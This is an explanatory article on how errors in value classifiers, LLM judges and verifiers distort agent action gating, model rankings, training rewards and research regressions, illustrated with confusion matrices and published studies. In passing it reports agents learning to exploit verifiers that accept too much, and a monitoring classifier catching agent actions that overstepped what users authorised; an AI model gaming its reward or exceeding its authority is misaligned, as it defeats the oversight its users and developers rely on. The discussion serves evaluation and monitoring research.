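# How errors in learned value classifiers propagate into agent decisions

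## What a value classifier is and where its labels go

A value classifier is a learned model that labels a state, an action or a text by how good, harmful, permitted or correct it is. Organisations use these classifiers when there is too much to check by hand. For example, a coding agent (a program built on a language model that edits files and runs commands on its own) can issue hundreds of commands in a working day, and a comparison of two chatbots can produce thousands of answers to grade. People or programs then use the labels to block commands, publish rankings or adjust an agent's training. Some labels are wrong, and how much harm they do depends on the pattern of the errors and on how the labels are used.

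Some value classifiers judge morality directly. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, built one to steer an agent through 25 text-based adventure games. They trained the language model RoBERTa-large further on everyday moral judgements, then gave it each action the agent was considering as a short sentence beginning with "I". The model returned a score for how immoral the action was. A score above a fixed threshold counted as "immoral", and the agent then subtracted 10 from its estimate of the action's worth, enough to effectively ban it.

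The judge, a language model that serves as a value classifier for the outputs of other models, is far more common today. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) analyses the simplest version, in which the judge reads a question and a response and marks the response "correct" or "incorrect". The evaluator then reports the share marked correct as the accuracy of the model under test. A verifier similarly accepts or rejects candidate answers, but its labels are used to select among the answers or to supply a reward in training. It can be a language model or an ordinary program, such as a software test suite.

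Other classifiers guide action even though their labels seem purely descriptive. A car has to brake for a person but not for a drifting plastic bag, so the label "person" determines what the car should do. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Its software could not determine whether she was a pedestrian, a vehicle or a bicycle, and it failed to predict her path, according to the federal report quoted in WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*. Similarly, the label "high-risk patient" in a hospital gives a patient access to a programme with specially trained nurses and extra primary-care visits, as Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* explains.

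### Error against which standard?

We judge whether a classifier erred by comparing its label with another label, usually a gold label. The gold label is treated as true and in most cases comes from careful human annotation. Lee and colleagues explicitly define a response as correct when humans judge it correct.

The rule annotators follow determines what counts as a classifier error. Hendrycks and colleagues marked an action as immoral if it was bad *pro tanto*, meaning that it has bad aspects which other considerations could outweigh. A classifier that accepts stealing medicine to save a life is wrong under that rule, but may well be right under one that weighs all considerations together. Hendrycks and colleagues note that any fixed coding of morals raises the question of whose morals it represents, and they strongly discourage using theirs in deployed systems. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*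 (2026), a study of what agents do after a database operation fails, uses a much narrower rule, under which an action is harmful if it causes a change that the task statement does not allow. Even so, its annotators disagreed about 31 of 200 episodes.

Whether a score is wrong sometimes depends on the standard used to judge it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019) examined a commercial risk score and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. The algorithm predicted the cost of care, and patients with poorer access to care cost less. A score can therefore track spending well and still be badly wrong about illness. Correcting the disparity would have raised the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

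Some items have no single right label. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, point out that reasonable raters can differ over whether a comment is toxic, and that forcing each rater to pick one answer hides the difference. They tested five commercial models as toxicity judges on one dataset. The usual validation method selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for several reasonable answers. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) reports a related effect in judges of code summaries and other software text, where pooling the human ratings into one label often makes a judge appear to match or surpass the human raters. Software tests avoid these disputes but have other faults, which is why Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, treats test results as "reference standards,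 not ground truth". Below, "truly harmful" means harmful by the evaluator's stated standard.

### Counting the errors

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 5% are truly harmful, and a classifier labels every one. The positive class, the one the classifier is meant to detect, is "harmful". The classifier's sensitivity, the share of harmful actions it labels harmful, is 0.90. Its specificity, the share of harmless actions it labels harmless, is 0.95. Multiplying these rates by the number of harmful and harmless actions gives the number of correct and incorrect labels in each class. A table of these counts is called a confusion matrix.

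| | Labelled harmful | Labelled harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 450 true positives | 50 false negatives | 500 |
| Truly harmless | 475 false positives | 9,025 true negatives | 9,500 |
| Total | 925 | 9,075 | 10,000 |

The classifier flags 925 actions, or 9.25%, nearly double the share that are actually harmful. Its precision, the share of flags that are right, is 450 out of 925, or 48.6%. More than half of the flags are false, even though the classifier mislabels only one harmless action in twenty, because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones nineteen to one. If only 1% of the actions were harmful, the same classifier would have a precision of about 15%. Precision therefore depends on the mix of actions being classified as well as on the classifier.

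Accuracy is a misleading measure here. The classifier labels 94.75% of the actions correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would be right about 95% of them.

Youden's J avoids that problem. It is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, or sensitivity minus the false positive rate, which gives 0.85 in the example. A perfect classifier has a J of 1, and an uninformative one, such as the program that never flags anything, has a J of 0. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) argues for choosing judges by J. In its example of 1,000 items with 83 violations, one judge caught 63 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while another caught 47 and raised 69. The second judge had higher accuracy (0.90 against 0.85), but the first had a higher J (0.61 against 0.49). The argument is sound for its intended use, comparing how often different models misbehave. It is less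 convincing elsewhere because J weights sensitivity and specificity equally, and few people who run a production database would consider a rise in the rate of undetected deletions no worse than an equal rise in the rate of needless interruptions.

Classifiers with similar J can have very different error rates. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a mode in which a classifier checks actions before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a false positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls and a false negative rate of 17% on 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped what the user authorised. That makes J about 0.83, close to the invented classifier's 0.85, but with far fewer false alarms and more misses. With only 52 cases, the true false negative rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The two rates are also not enough to calculate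 precision, because the dangerous actions came from a separate collection. About 92% of the blocks would be right if 5% of the checked actions were dangerous, but only about 17% would be if one in a thousand were.

### Kinds of error

An error is random if nothing about the item except its true label predicts the error. For example, a classifier might label a borderline command "harmful" on one run and "harmless" on the next. An error is systematic if it depends on an identifiable feature of the input. For example, programmers use a command named "kill" to stop a stalled program, and a classifier that flags every action containing that word will keep making the same mistake however many actions it labels. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* makes a similar distinction, stating that a larger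 study reduces random error but that systematic error would remain in an infinitely large one.

Even when a classifier mislabels single items at random, its total can be wrong. In the running example, all 525 errors could be random and the classifier would still flag 9.25% of a million actions, because false alarms far outnumber misses. Epidemiologists therefore count both random and systematic misclassification as sources of bias. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) separates "judgment biases", which follow irrelevant features such as length or tone, from "judgment errors", which arise because the judge lacks the knowledge to assess an answer. The distinction is useful for repairing judges, but errors from ignorance can be systematic too. For example, a judge that misunderstands an idiom may get every question about that idiom wrong.

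When comparing groups, it also matters whether the classifier's error is non-differential, meaning that its rate depends only on the true label. Suppose agent A does harm in 5% of its actions and agent B in 10%, and the classifier has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity for both. It flags 9.25% of A's actions and 13.5% of B's. The order is right, but the measured gap is 4.25 percentage points instead of 5.

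Error is differential if its rate also depends on something else in the analysis, such as which agent acted. Suppose both agents do harm in 5% of their actions, but B works mostly on the command line, where "kill" is an everyday word, and the classifier's specificity for B drops to 0.90 as a result. The classifier then flags 14% of B's actions and 9.25% of A's, so B appears to do harm about 50% more often than A, although their true rates are equal. Accuracy over the two agents together is still above 92%. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) makes this point about judges generally, tracing the bias in a comparison to the difference between the groups' errors, which a pooled accuracy figure does not reveal.

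Differential error occurs in practice. Li compared three judges' verdicts on coding agents with the results of running the software tests. All three judges' errors depended on which agent had written the code, even after he allowed for the task and whether the code worked. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that error rates measured on one agent do not generally carry over to another.

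### Five uses of a label

The most common use of the labels is to average them into a score for ranking models on a leaderboard or deciding whether to release one. Misses and false alarms cancel out in the average, so a poor classifier can produce an accurate score by luck. Even a fairly good classifier can label 925 actions harmful when only 500 are.

Researchers also use labels as variables. For example, they might study whether agents do more harm late in long sessions, using a classifier to decide which actions were harmful. Classifier errors can distort the result if they are linked to the other variable. If the classifier wrongly flags more actions as harmful when transcripts are long, harm will appear to increase even if it doesn't.

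When a program uses the label to decide whether an action goes ahead, wrongly blocked actions don't offset wrongly allowed ones. In the running example, 475 harmless actions are stopped and 50 harmful ones go ahead. A needless block may only require a retry, while a missed deletion may be permanent. Guerdan and colleagues therefore assess judges in two ways, by matching decisions item by item for filtering and by matching totals for estimating how common something is. A classifier with known errors can still catch more dangerous actions than human reviewers do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one dangerous command planted among their routine permission prompts. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier caught 89%.

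When a classifier picks the best of several candidates, only the differences between candidates for the same task matter. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, studied 5,000 prompts with four answers each. The judge's scores correlated moderately with the reference scores (0.47), yet choosing by them captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect choice would have brought over random choice. Much of the agreement came from prompts whose answers were all good or all bad, which doesn't help in choosing among them. A model that picks well also may not filter well. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team at Alibaba compared models as graders of generated code. Qwen 3.7 Plus was much better than DeepSeek V4 Pro at finding the best candidate (67.3% against 54.5%), but the code that passed its filter did slightly worse on the tests (0.595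 against 0.611).

Finally, a label can serve as a reward in training, where it changes the agent's policy, the rule the agent uses to choose its actions or outputs. If the verifier that assigns the label accepts some kind of bad answer, training makes that kind of answer more frequent, so whether the verifier wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects can matter more than how often it errs. In a test on a small model and a narrow family of permission rules, *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) found that agents learned to exploit verifiers that accepted too much, while verifiers that rejected too much only weakened the learning. The accuracy of the reward did not predict which would happen. An error rate measured before training is therefore a poor guide to the rate afterwards, because training moves the agent towards answers the verifier gets wrong.

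## How misclassification distorts averages, comparisons and regressions

When an evaluator averages a classifier's labels, the expected result depends on three numbers: the true rate of harm, which statisticians often write as θ, and the classifier's sensitivity and specificity. Adding the share of actions the classifier rightly flags to the share it wrongly flags gives the naive rate p, the estimate that treats the labels as the truth:

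p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

In the running example this is 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.25%. Rearranging the formula gives p = (1 − specificity) + J × θ, a straight line that rises from 5% for an agent that never does harm to only 90% for one that always does. The naive rate is therefore too high when harm is rare and too low when harm is common.

The measured rate equals the true rate when misses and false alarms are equally numerous, which happens at θ = (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), or one third in the running example. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge that accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. For this judge, the two rates are equal at 75%, so a model that is right half the time scores 60%, while a model that is right 90% of the time scores 84%.

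Two classifiers with nearly the same J can have very different crossing points. For the Claude Code classifier described above, the crossing point is only about 2.3%, because it rarely raises a false alarm. If 5% of actions were dangerous, it would flag about 4.5% of all actions, slightly too few.

### When the label is the outcome

Comparisons between groups can still hold when classification errors make a single average badly wrong. Ordinary significance tests assume that every classification is correct. In his 1954 paper *Misclassification in 2 x 2 Tables*, Bross asked what happens to their conclusions when some are wrong. His examples came from medicine, where it is clear whether a patient lived or died, but doctors often miss one disease and overdiagnose another because other conditions resemble it.

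If the errors are non-differential, the false positive rate adds nearly the same amount to both groups, and the difference between the naive rates is J times the true difference. Gullen, Bearman and Johnson (1968) give this formula for comparing disease rates in two populations in *Effects of Misclassification in Epidemiologic Studies*. With J at 0.85, the agents with true rates of 5% and 10% appeared 0.85 × 5 = 4.25 points apart in the earlier example. Ratios are distorted more, since the second agent's true rate is twice the first's but its naive rate is only 1.46 times as high.

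Agents with equal true rates get equal naive rates on average, so non-differential error doesn't create spurious differences between them. But it makes real differences harder to detect, and in this example an evaluator would need about twice as many actions to detect the gap as reliably as with perfect labels.

The same reasoning applies to a linear regression, which fits a straight line to how an outcome changes with another variable. If the true rate of harm rises by 2 percentage points for every hour an agent works, the naive rate rises by only 1.7, because p = (1 − specificity) + J × θ multiplies every change in θ by J, which is 0.85 here.

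This shrinkage can surprise people who know the standard theory of measurement error, which usually starts from "classical" error. Bound, Brown and Mathiowetz, in *Measurement error in survey data*, define this as error unrelated to the true value, to the other variables and to the errors in them. For example, a stopwatch might read a little high or low at random. Hausman (2001), in *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis*, explains that classical error in an outcome leaves the slope right on average and only makes it less precise.

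Classical error in an explanatory variable flattens the slope because it spreads out the measured values but leaves the outcomes unchanged. The slope is multiplied by a factor equal to the variance of the true values divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the noise. If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the true values, this factor is 0.8. Hausman calls this tendency to produce small estimates the "iron law of econometrics".

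A yes-or-no label can't have classical error, because the possible mistakes depend on the true value. A harmful action can only be mislabeled as 0, and a harmless one only as 1. In the running example, the average error is −0.10 for harmful actions and +0.05 for harmless ones. The error is therefore negatively correlated with the true value, and the 0.15 gap between these averages reduces the slope from 1 to 0.85. *The neglected problem of measurement error in categorical data* (1985) argued for this reason that errors in binary data are probably more serious than errors in continuous measurements.

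Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton (1998), in *Misclassification of the Dependent Variable in a Discrete-Response Setting*, studied probit and logit models, the usual regressions for yes-or-no outcomes. If the errors are non-differential, a variable's effect on the probability of a positive label is J times its effect on the true probability, so the direction is right as long as J is above zero. But an ordinary probit or logit fitted to the wrong labels gives wrong coefficients, however large the sample is.

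Meyer and Mittag (2014), in *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models*, proved that misclassification shrinks every slope in a linear regression by the same factor if the errors don't depend on the explanatory variables. A researcher can then still trust the relative size of two effects. The paper also shows that this isn't true when the errors do depend on those variables, and isn't necessarily true of probit coefficients.

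### When the label is the explanatory variable

Researchers may also want to measure the effects of harmful actions. Suppose users complain after 30% of harmful actions and 20% of harmless ones, so the true effect of harm is 10 percentage points. A researcher with only the classifier's labels compares flagged actions with unflagged ones. About 48.6% of flagged actions and 0.6% of unflagged actions are harmful, so users complain after 24.9% of flagged actions and 20.1% of unflagged ones. The estimated effect is 4.8 points, less than half the true effect.

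The shrinkage factor is the share of flagged actions that are harmful minus the share of unflagged actions that are harmful. This equals precision plus negative predictive value (the share of unflagged actions that are harmless) minus one, which here is 0.486 + 0.994 − 1, or 0.48. The econometric treatment goes back to *Regression with a binary independent variable subject to errors of observation* (Aigner, 1973). *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) explains that each labelled group is a mixture of the two true groups, so the labelled groups differ less than the true groups do.

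Unlike J, this factor depends on how common harm is. The table keeps sensitivity at 0.90 and specificity at 0.95.

| Truly harmful | Labelled harmful | Slope factor, label as outcome | Slope factor, label as explanatory variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.85% | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 5% | 9.25% | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| 20% | 22.0% | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| 50% | 47.5% | 0.85 | 0.85 |

When only 1% of actions are harmful, precision is so low that a 10-point effect appears as 1.5 points. A classifier can therefore look adequate on a balanced test set, half harmful and half harmless, but will hide most of the effect in a study where harmful actions are this rare.

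If both variables contain independent errors, the two factors multiply. Gullen and colleagues give an example in which half the sample has the risk factor and every error rate is 10%. Each variable then multiplies the difference by 0.8, so the apparent difference is 0.64 of the real one. In the complaints example, using another classifier with a J of 0.85 to detect the complaints would cut the measured effect from 4.8 points to 4.1.

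### How the safer agent can look worse

In the cases so far, the classifier's errors have depended only on an action's true label, and they have shrunk the estimated effects without reversing them. Differential error, where the error rates also depend on something else, such as which agent acted, can reverse them. Suppose 5% of agent A's actions and 4% of agent B's are harmful. The classifier has a sensitivity of 0.90 for both agents, but its specificity is 0.95 for A and 0.92 for B.

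| Share of all actions | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 5.00% | 4.00% |
| Harmful and flagged | 4.50% | 3.60% |
| Harmless but flagged | 4.75% | 7.68% |
| Naive rate | 9.25% | 11.28% |

B is the safer agent but appears to do about a fifth more harm than A. A much smaller difference in specificity would be enough to reverse the order, since B looks worse as soon as the specificity on B falls below about 0.941. (Researchers have measured reversals like this in real model comparisons, as a later section describes.)

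Differences in sensitivity matter much less when harm is rare. If specificity were 0.95 for both agents and sensitivity were 0.90 for B, sensitivity for A would have to fall below 0.73 to reverse the order. Goldberg (1975), in *The Effects of Misclassification on the Bias*, reached a similar conclusion about medical screening, finding that false positive rates, and especially the difference between them, cause most of the bias when comparing two proportions. An evaluator comparing two fairly safe agents should therefore first check whether one agent's harmless actions trigger more false alarms than the other's.

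A less accurate classifier can even produce a better estimate than a more accurate one. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated 10,000 patient records to estimate whether a drug causes an adverse event. The true logistic regression coefficient was 1.0. The least accurate of three annotators flipped 15% of labels at random and gave the closest estimate, about 0.62. A second annotator was almost 94% accurate but mostly missed events in patients who had taken the drug, and gave 0.37. A third was equally accurate but mostly missed events in the comparison group, and gave 1.43.

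Meyer and Mittag show that when the outcome in a linear regression is misclassified, the bias equals the slope from regressing the errors on the explanatory variables. False alarms that cluster in long sessions raise the estimated effect of session length, and misses that cluster there lower it. Knowing the average error rates isn't enough to correct this. In every case Meyer and Mittag examined, estimators based on the false assumption that the errors were unrelated to the explanatory variables made the bias worse.

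Farahat studied a case in which the label was the explanatory variable. A language model labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not, and a regression using those labels estimated that remote jobs paid about 9% more. Correcting for the labelling errors raised the estimate to about 15%. The model rarely labelled an on-site job as remote, but it missed 55% of the remote jobs, and the ones it missed paid about 8% more than comparable ones it caught. It tended to catch short postings that mentioned remote work at the top and to miss long ones that mentioned it once, and the long postings were for better-paid jobs. When Farahat kept the number of misses the same but chose them at random, about two thirds of the bias disappeared, so most of the bias came from which jobs the model missed rather than how many.

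### Why more data makes it worse

A confidence interval shows how far off an estimate might be because the sample is limited, but it doesn't account for wrong labels. More data can therefore make an evaluator more certain of a wrong rate. In the running example, the naive rate is 9.25%, nearly twice the true rate of 5%. With 100 actions, its 95% interval is roughly 3.6% to 14.9%, which happens to include the true rate. The interval narrows to 8.7% to 9.8% with 10,000 actions and 9.2% to 9.3% with a million, and both exclude the true rate.

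A larger sample also makes the reversed ranking look more certain. With 1,000 actions from each agent, the apparent 2-point gap is only about 1.5 standard errors, so a careful evaluator would probably call the agents tied. With 10,000 actions each, the gap is 4.7 standard errors, and the same evaluator would confidently name the wrong agent as safer.

In *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning*, Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues (2024) analysed the case where sampling error and classification error are of similar size, and showed that naive intervals for a regression have about the right width but the wrong centre. They argue that bias is the real problem, although economists concerned about such variables had mostly worried about standard errors. In Farahat's job data, the naive 95% interval contained the true coefficient in none of 200 resamples.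 Because a language model can label a million texts almost as easily as a thousand, many studies using one will be large enough for bias to be the main source of error.

### Does error only weaken findings?

Many researchers treat measurement error as a reason to trust a positive result more. They reason that if error shrinks effects, the real effect must be at least as large as the observed one. Gullen and colleagues found "some comfort" in this, since under their assumptions misclassification never makes the difference in rates within a sample look larger than it is. The argument is still in use. *Addressing Critiques of the Evidence Linking Fluoride and Children's IQ* defends its conclusions partly on the grounds that an association found despite non-differential error may really be stronger.

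This holds on average for a comparison of two groups with non-differential, independent errors and a J above zero, but a particular significant result can still overstate the true gap. Suppose an evaluator samples 250 actions from each of the two agents with true rates of 5% and 10%. To be statistically significant, the measured gap has to exceed about 4.6 points with perfect labels and about 5.5 points with the classifier's labels. The classifier's labels give an average gap of 4.25 points, but every significant result in the right direction overstates the true gap of 5 points.

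Loken and Gelman's *Measurement error and the replication crisis* rejects the assumption that error always reduces effect sizes. In Retraction Watch's *Why traditional statistics are often "counterproductive to research the human sciences"* (2017), they warn that a significant result from very noisy data is more likely to be an overestimate and can even have the wrong sign. Replication Index's *Loken and Gelman are still wrong* (2023) objects that they confused measurement error with sampling error, and that random measurement error on its own still shrinks effects. The objection is right about the average of all estimates, but readers mostly see the significant ones. This selection bias fades in very large samples, where even a shrunken effect easily reaches significance.

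One exception that doesn't fade arises when researchers compare group averages instead of individual cases, as *Bias magnification in ecologic studies* explains. Suppose a researcher plots many teams' complaint rates against the share of each team's agent actions that the classifier flagged. If the true share of harmful actions ranges from 0% to 10% across teams, the flagged share ranges from 5% to 13.5%. The same rise in complaints is then spread over a narrower range, so the slope gets steeper by a factor of 1/0.85. A true 10-point effect looks like 11.8 points in the team averages but 4.8 points in the individual actions, even though the classifier and its errors are the same in both analyses.

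Errors in two variables can also be linked. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* gives the example of people who report their exposure and their illness on the same questionnaire. A language model that labels the agent's harm and the user's annoyance from one transcript creates a similar risk. If an angry tone makes the model more likely to wrongly apply both labels, harm and annoyance will seem related even if they aren't.

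The assumption fails most seriously in regressions with several explanatory variables. Suppose working on the command line has no effect on complaints, but 10% of command-line actions are harmful, compared with 2% of other actions. Complaints will then be 0.8 points more common after command-line work. Controlling for true harm would remove this difference.

Controlling for the classifier's label doesn't remove the apparent effect of command-line work on complaints. Among flagged actions, 67% of command-line actions are truly harmful, compared with 27% of the others, so command-line work appears to raise complaints by 4 points in this group. If half of all actions are on the command line, a regression that controls for the label gives command-line work an effect of about 0.45 points, more than half of the original 0.8. The classifier's errors are non-differential, since its sensitivity and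 specificity are the same in both settings, but they still produce an effect where none exists. Nobody would notice this effect in a few thousand actions, but it would be highly statistically significant in a million.

Brunner and Austin (2009), in *Inflation of Type I error rate in multiple regression*, measured how often this happens in 75 million simulated datasets. The variable they tested had no effect, so a standard test should have found one only 5% of the time. In one set of simulations, noise made up 10% of the variance of each measured variable, and the variable that did matter explained a quarter of the variance in the outcome. At the strongest correlation between the two variables in their published table, the rate of false findings was 9% with 50 observations and 74% with 1,000. In a separate test with misclassified binary variables, 983 of 1,000 simulations produced a false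 finding, but the control variable was wrong 40% of the time, a much higher error rate than that of most classifiers in use.

The false effect can also outweigh a real one. In another of their simulations, a variable with a small negative effect often came out as significantly positive. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) also found that the bias from a misclassified variable can grow as its correlation with another explanatory variable rises.

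Brunner and Austin describe a case where this mattered for public policy. Early evaluations of Head Start, the US preschool programme, found that children in its summer-only version did worse on an educational test than children who had not attended, even after researchers controlled for socioeconomic status. Some concluded that the programme might be harmful. Critics replied that the studies had measured socioeconomic status with error and so had only partly controlled for it. Later analyses that allowed for this error ruled out the harmful effect, and the only remaining dispute was whether the data showed a benefit.

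## Errors of language models that label text for research

Social scientists often turn large bodies of text into numbers, an approach the field calls "text as data". For example, to find out whether one party's manifestos are further right on the economy than another's, a researcher might define what counts as a right-wing sentence, have a model label every sentence, and compare the shares in a regression. Researchers used to label text with word lists or classifiers trained on hand-labelled texts, but many now give written instructions to a language model.

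Grimmer and Stewart (2013), in *Text as Data*, argued that researchers have to check a method each time they use it, because one that works on one collection of texts may fail on another. Their rule, "validate, validate, validate", is the best known in the field. For a classifier, this means showing that it reproduces careful human labels on texts it wasn't trained on. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, apply the rule to language models. They advise researchers to keep the human-labelled test texts out of the prompt, to decide in advance how much agreement the analysis needs, and to include test texts from every subgroup they plan to compare.

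*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 93 papers on labelling social science text with language models. Of these, 85 recommended the practice, at least under some conditions, and 48 of the 85 disregarded validation.

Researchers usually validate a classifier by checking whether it labels single texts correctly, but they often want to know a proportion, such as the share of blog posts that attack a candidate. *A Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science* (Hopkins and King, 2010) pointed out that a method can label a high percentage of texts correctly and still get the proportions badly wrong.

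Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts attack the candidate. One classifier misses 60 of them and wrongly flags 60 other posts, so it is 88% accurate, but its total is correct because the errors cancel. Another misses 80 and wrongly flags none, so it is 92% accurate but counts only 20 attacks. Jerzak, King and Strezhnev (2022), in *An Improved Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*, likewise warn that the bias in an estimated proportion can grow as accuracy rises. Both papers favour estimating the proportions directly, without labelling each text. This works well for totals, but a regression on individual posts still needs a label for each post.

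### How often model labels change a conclusion

Baumann and colleagues tested what happens to such regressions when a language model supplies the labels. They collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies, including spotting humour and classifying the ideology of tweets. They had 18 language models label the texts, using five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels.

They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than in another. About half the groupings were based on information about the texts, such as the author's sex or party, and the rest on features of the texts themselves, such as whether they contained the word "economy". For each hypothesis, they ran one regression with human labels and one with each set of model labels. They counted an error if a regression with model labels gave a different result from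 the one with human labels, either in whether there was a statistically significant difference or in its direction.

GPT-4o did best overall. Its labels produced a false finding in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed no significant difference. When the human labels did show one, GPT-4o's labels missed it in 32% of cases and reversed it in 4%. Its overall error rate, the average of the rate of false findings and the combined rate of missed and reversed differences, was 31%. The smallest models had an overall error rate of about 50%, close to the 53% for labels assigned at random. Even when GPT-4o got the direction right, its estimate was within 10% of the human-label estimate only 2.7% of the time.

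Random labels missed 93% of the real differences but gave false findings in only 8% of cases, less than a third of GPT-4o's rate. Since random errors rarely create differences between groups, GPT-4o's high rate suggests that its errors often differ between groups.

Some of these errors are less serious than they sound. For example, a p-value of 0.06 with human labels and 0.04 with model labels counts as a false finding, although the two results are nearly the same. The rate of false findings was highest near the 0.05 threshold, at almost 70%, but they also occurred far from it. The models tested are also old as of late 2026, and newer ones would probably do better. Increasing size alone had diminishing returns, however. The error rate of Meta's Llama models fell by 14 percentage points between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, but by only 5 more between 8 billion and 70 billion.

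Baumann and colleagues use the term "LLM hacking" for wrong conclusions that result from the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether or not the researcher meant to mislead. The name comes from "p-hacking", which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. For 94% of the hypotheses where human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. Where human labels did show a difference, at least one combination failed to detect it in 98% of cases and reversed it in 68%.

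Some of this is due to the number of attempts, since 90 independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one false finding 99% of the time. But readers who see only the published combination of model and prompt can't tell how many others the researcher tried. Even with only the seven best models, a false finding was possible for 70% of the hypotheses. Registering the models and prompts in advance, and reporting the results from all of them, would make this selection much harder.

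### Human labels alone or a corrected estimate?

Researchers with a few human labels often use them where they exist and the model's labels everywhere else. In the same study, regressions that used model labels alone or this mixture gave false findings in 30–38% of cases. Using only 100 human-labelled texts reduced this to about 10%.

The study also tested two statistical corrections, design-based supervised learning and confidence-driven inference, which use the human labels to adjust the regression for the model's errors. Both reduced false findings, and confidence-driven inference lowered the rate of false findings to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But the corrected regressions missed many more real differences than the simple mixture did, by up to 60 percentage points. The mixture missed fewer partly because it reports differences too readily, whether or not they are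 real.

With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone gave the lowest rate of false findings for any given rate of missed and reversed differences, and an overall error rate of about 20%. This supports collecting more human labels, but it doesn't show that model labels are useless in a very large corpus. Many of the datasets were small, and the human sample could make up as much as 70% of a dataset. A sample of 1,000 covers half of the data used to define the right answer in a dataset of 2,000 texts, but only 0.1% in a corpus of a million, where it would miss small differences that the full corpus could reveal.

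### Why a high score is not enough

Researchers often defend model labels by reporting accuracy or F1, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity. Baumann and colleagues used weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores of the classes, weighted by class size. In the running example of 10,000 agent actions, F1 is 0.63 for the harmful class and 0.97 for the harmless class. Because 95% of the actions are harmless, the weighted F1 is 0.95 even though the classifier flags nearly twice as many actions as are truly harmful, and a program that never flagged anything would still score 0.93.

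The error in a comparison between groups can also be much larger than the model's overall error rate. Suppose a model labels 95% of texts correctly across two equally large groups. If all its errors are false alarms in one group and misses in the other, the measured gap between the groups can be wrong by 10 percentage points. If one group contains only a tenth of the texts but all of the errors, the gap can be wrong by as much as 50 points.

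In the LLM hacking study, higher F1 was generally associated with fewer wrong conclusions. But on one essay-labelling task, some combinations of model and prompt had a weighted F1 of 0.93 and an overall error rate of 50% in the conclusions. A regression predicting the errors from F1, the task, the model and other factors explained only 15% of the variation, and F1 accounted for about 8% of that. Agreement among human annotators had no significant correlation with the error rate.

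Models with similar scores can also make different mistakes. Yang and Wang compared models on MMLU-Pro, a test of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. Even among models with accuracy above 60%, any two answered 16% to 38% of the questions differently. To see whether such differences affect research, Yang and Wang replaced the human labels in two published studies with labels from eight language models.

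The first study was a randomised trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 pupils in 30 US schools. Human raters' scores for social studies essays had given an effect of 0.44. Scores from all eight models also showed a significant benefit, but the estimates were smaller, from 0.19 to 0.35. Gemma-3-27B gave the closest estimate, although its scores correlated less well with the human scores (0.65) than those of gpt-oss-120B, which had the highest correlation (0.73). If scoring errors were unrelated to the programme, a standardised effect would shrink roughly in proportion to this correlation, so gpt-oss-120B should have come closer. Some models' errors may therefore have differed between the two groups' essays.

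The second study tested whether Russian state television credits officials with good economic news more often than it blames them for bad news. With labels from crowdsourced human coders, the estimated difference was about 24 percentage points in the officials' favour. Some models reproduced this result, but two of the eight gave the opposite one. One was Gemma-3-27B, which had come closest in the literacy trial. This supports Grimmer and Stewart's view that a method has to be validated again for each use. The human coders may have made mistakes too, but at least some of the models must be wrong, because their results conflict.

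### Wording, roles and famous names

A label can also depend on details the researcher never meant to measure. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked language models to choose between the same two business models while varying the instructions.

| What changed in the instructions | Shift in the choice, in percentage points |
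|---|---|
| Asking which is "better written" instead of which is more likely to succeed or a better idea | 12–13 |
| Answering as a founder instead of an investor | 16 |
| Answering as a founder instead of an environmental activist | 85 |
| Restructuring the sentence but keeping its meaning | 8–28 |
| Naming Peter Thiel or Elon Musk as a backer instead of an unknown person | 12–13 |

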